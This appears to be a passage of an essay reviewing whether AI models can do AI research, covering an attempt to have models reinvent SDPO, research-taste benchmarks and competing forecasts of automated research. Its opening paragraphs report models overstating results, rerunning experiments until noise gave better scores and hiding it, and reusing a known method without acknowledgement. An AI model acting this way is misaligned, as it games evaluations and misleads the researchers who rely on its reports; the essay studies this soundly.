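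On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Its method made training much slower, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model claimed in its report that it did. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and hid or played this down in their reports. Scores are easy to compute in this kind of research, but a noisy score is a much weaker check than a formal proof, and extra search can exploit the noise.

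SDPO was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it, and it searched the code for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Exposure to the method helped, but none of the models matched the original result. This looks like a small case of the paradigm tax, because training on one paper about a technique, and perhaps a few discussions of it, is not enough for a model to master it.

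The comparison is demanding because SDPO is a published success, and the many human ideas that failed never became papers. Owen and Bye compared the models with a paper, not with researchers who had the same task and budget, and most researchers would probably not have invented SDPO either. The test also covers only one method. It shows that these models could not reliably produce a good new technique on demand, but it does not show how far they are behind a typical researcher.

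TasteVal and Epoch's test are compatible. A model can be good at choosing the next experiment on a given problem and poor at coming up with an idea that changes the method. Tests of judgement show a similar gap:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 14 points, so Fable 5 may have done no better than guessing.
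- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. An excellent idea that no scientist had would count against a model here.
- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

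### Two forecasts from similar evidence

In June, Patel left open whether AI that learns inefficiently could still solve the remaining research problems, but by November he thought it could. Earlier in the year he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

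Mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel argues that mathematicians want proofs mainly for the understanding they bring, whereas AI companies care mostly about whether a new method works. Persistently trying well-defined ideas should therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Patel also cites the independent evaluator METR, which concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI.

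In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still does not think the models generalise well. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He expects that narrow skill at AI research will produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that general ability will follow.

One critic objected that most of the work is defining a measure of progress that a system can't cheat. Patel answered that AI research already has such measures, and named the loss on held-out text as the clearest. But that is an in-distribution score, and a method can lower it without improving performance on unfamiliar tasks. His other suggestions come closer to measuring generalisation. One is how quickly a system masters a new video game, and another is whether a model trained only on pre-1700 text could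 work out general relativity. The second would need a separate training run for every attempt, so researchers could not use it nearly as often as a loss.

The critic also asked where the data would come from. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training texts and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better texts explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the texts came from better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects. This is a good reply for pretraining, but it doesn't cover the expert examples that Patel considered essential in June.

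Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the re-analysis of the Chinchilla formula, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI research will become self-reinforcing in this way within three years. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50% and expects data inefficiency to disappear quickly once AI does the research. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

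The disagreement is mainly about what AI researchers could achieve with fixed computation and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to expect efficiency gains of many orders of magnitude before progress runs out. METR's finding does not settle this, because companies keep adding computers while their AI improves. Nobody has measured r (see the earlier table) with computation held fixed.

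In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large experiments within a few years, which would make new ideas much easier to test. But he doesn't think faster experiments will make the models very different in nature.

Erdil's forecast is slow only compared with other forecasts. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
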